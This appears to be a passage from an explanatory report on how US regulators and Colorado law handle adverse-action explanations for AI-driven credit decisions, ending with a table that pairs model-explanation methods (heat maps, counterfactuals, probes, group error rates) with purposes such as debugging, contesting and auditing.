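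In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on giving reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew it and many other documents in May 2025, describing such guidance as generally non-binding (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal didn't change the duty to give reasons. According to Liput's column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), the bureau issued a new circular in May 2026 that holds lenders who use complex algorithms to the same duty to give specific, accurate reasons, even if nobody can interpret the model. Liput heads a firm that sells risk management to lenders. The three main changes to Regulation B in July 2026, as described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, don't change the duty either.

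NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. The group says new guidance from the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason.

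Colorado has taken a simpler approach. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A list of data doesn't explain how the model used it, but an applicant can spot a wrong income figure without understanding the model, and the bank can provide the list without an explanation method.

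### Which explanation for which purpose?

| Purpose | Suitable explanations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Grouped heat maps to suggest a cue, then edited inputs to test it | A developer's time, and the risk of missing cues that are hard to see |
| Contesting a decision | Counterfactuals, or the main reasons from an additive model | Checking that the reasons are true of the model and useful to the person |
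| Auditing a model | Error rates by group and edited inputs; probes or neuron descriptions if the auditor can see inside | Labelled data, access to the model and, for neuron descriptions, a lot of computation |
| Learning from a model | Concepts from inside the model, with examples to practise on | Experts' time, and a model that knows something they don't |
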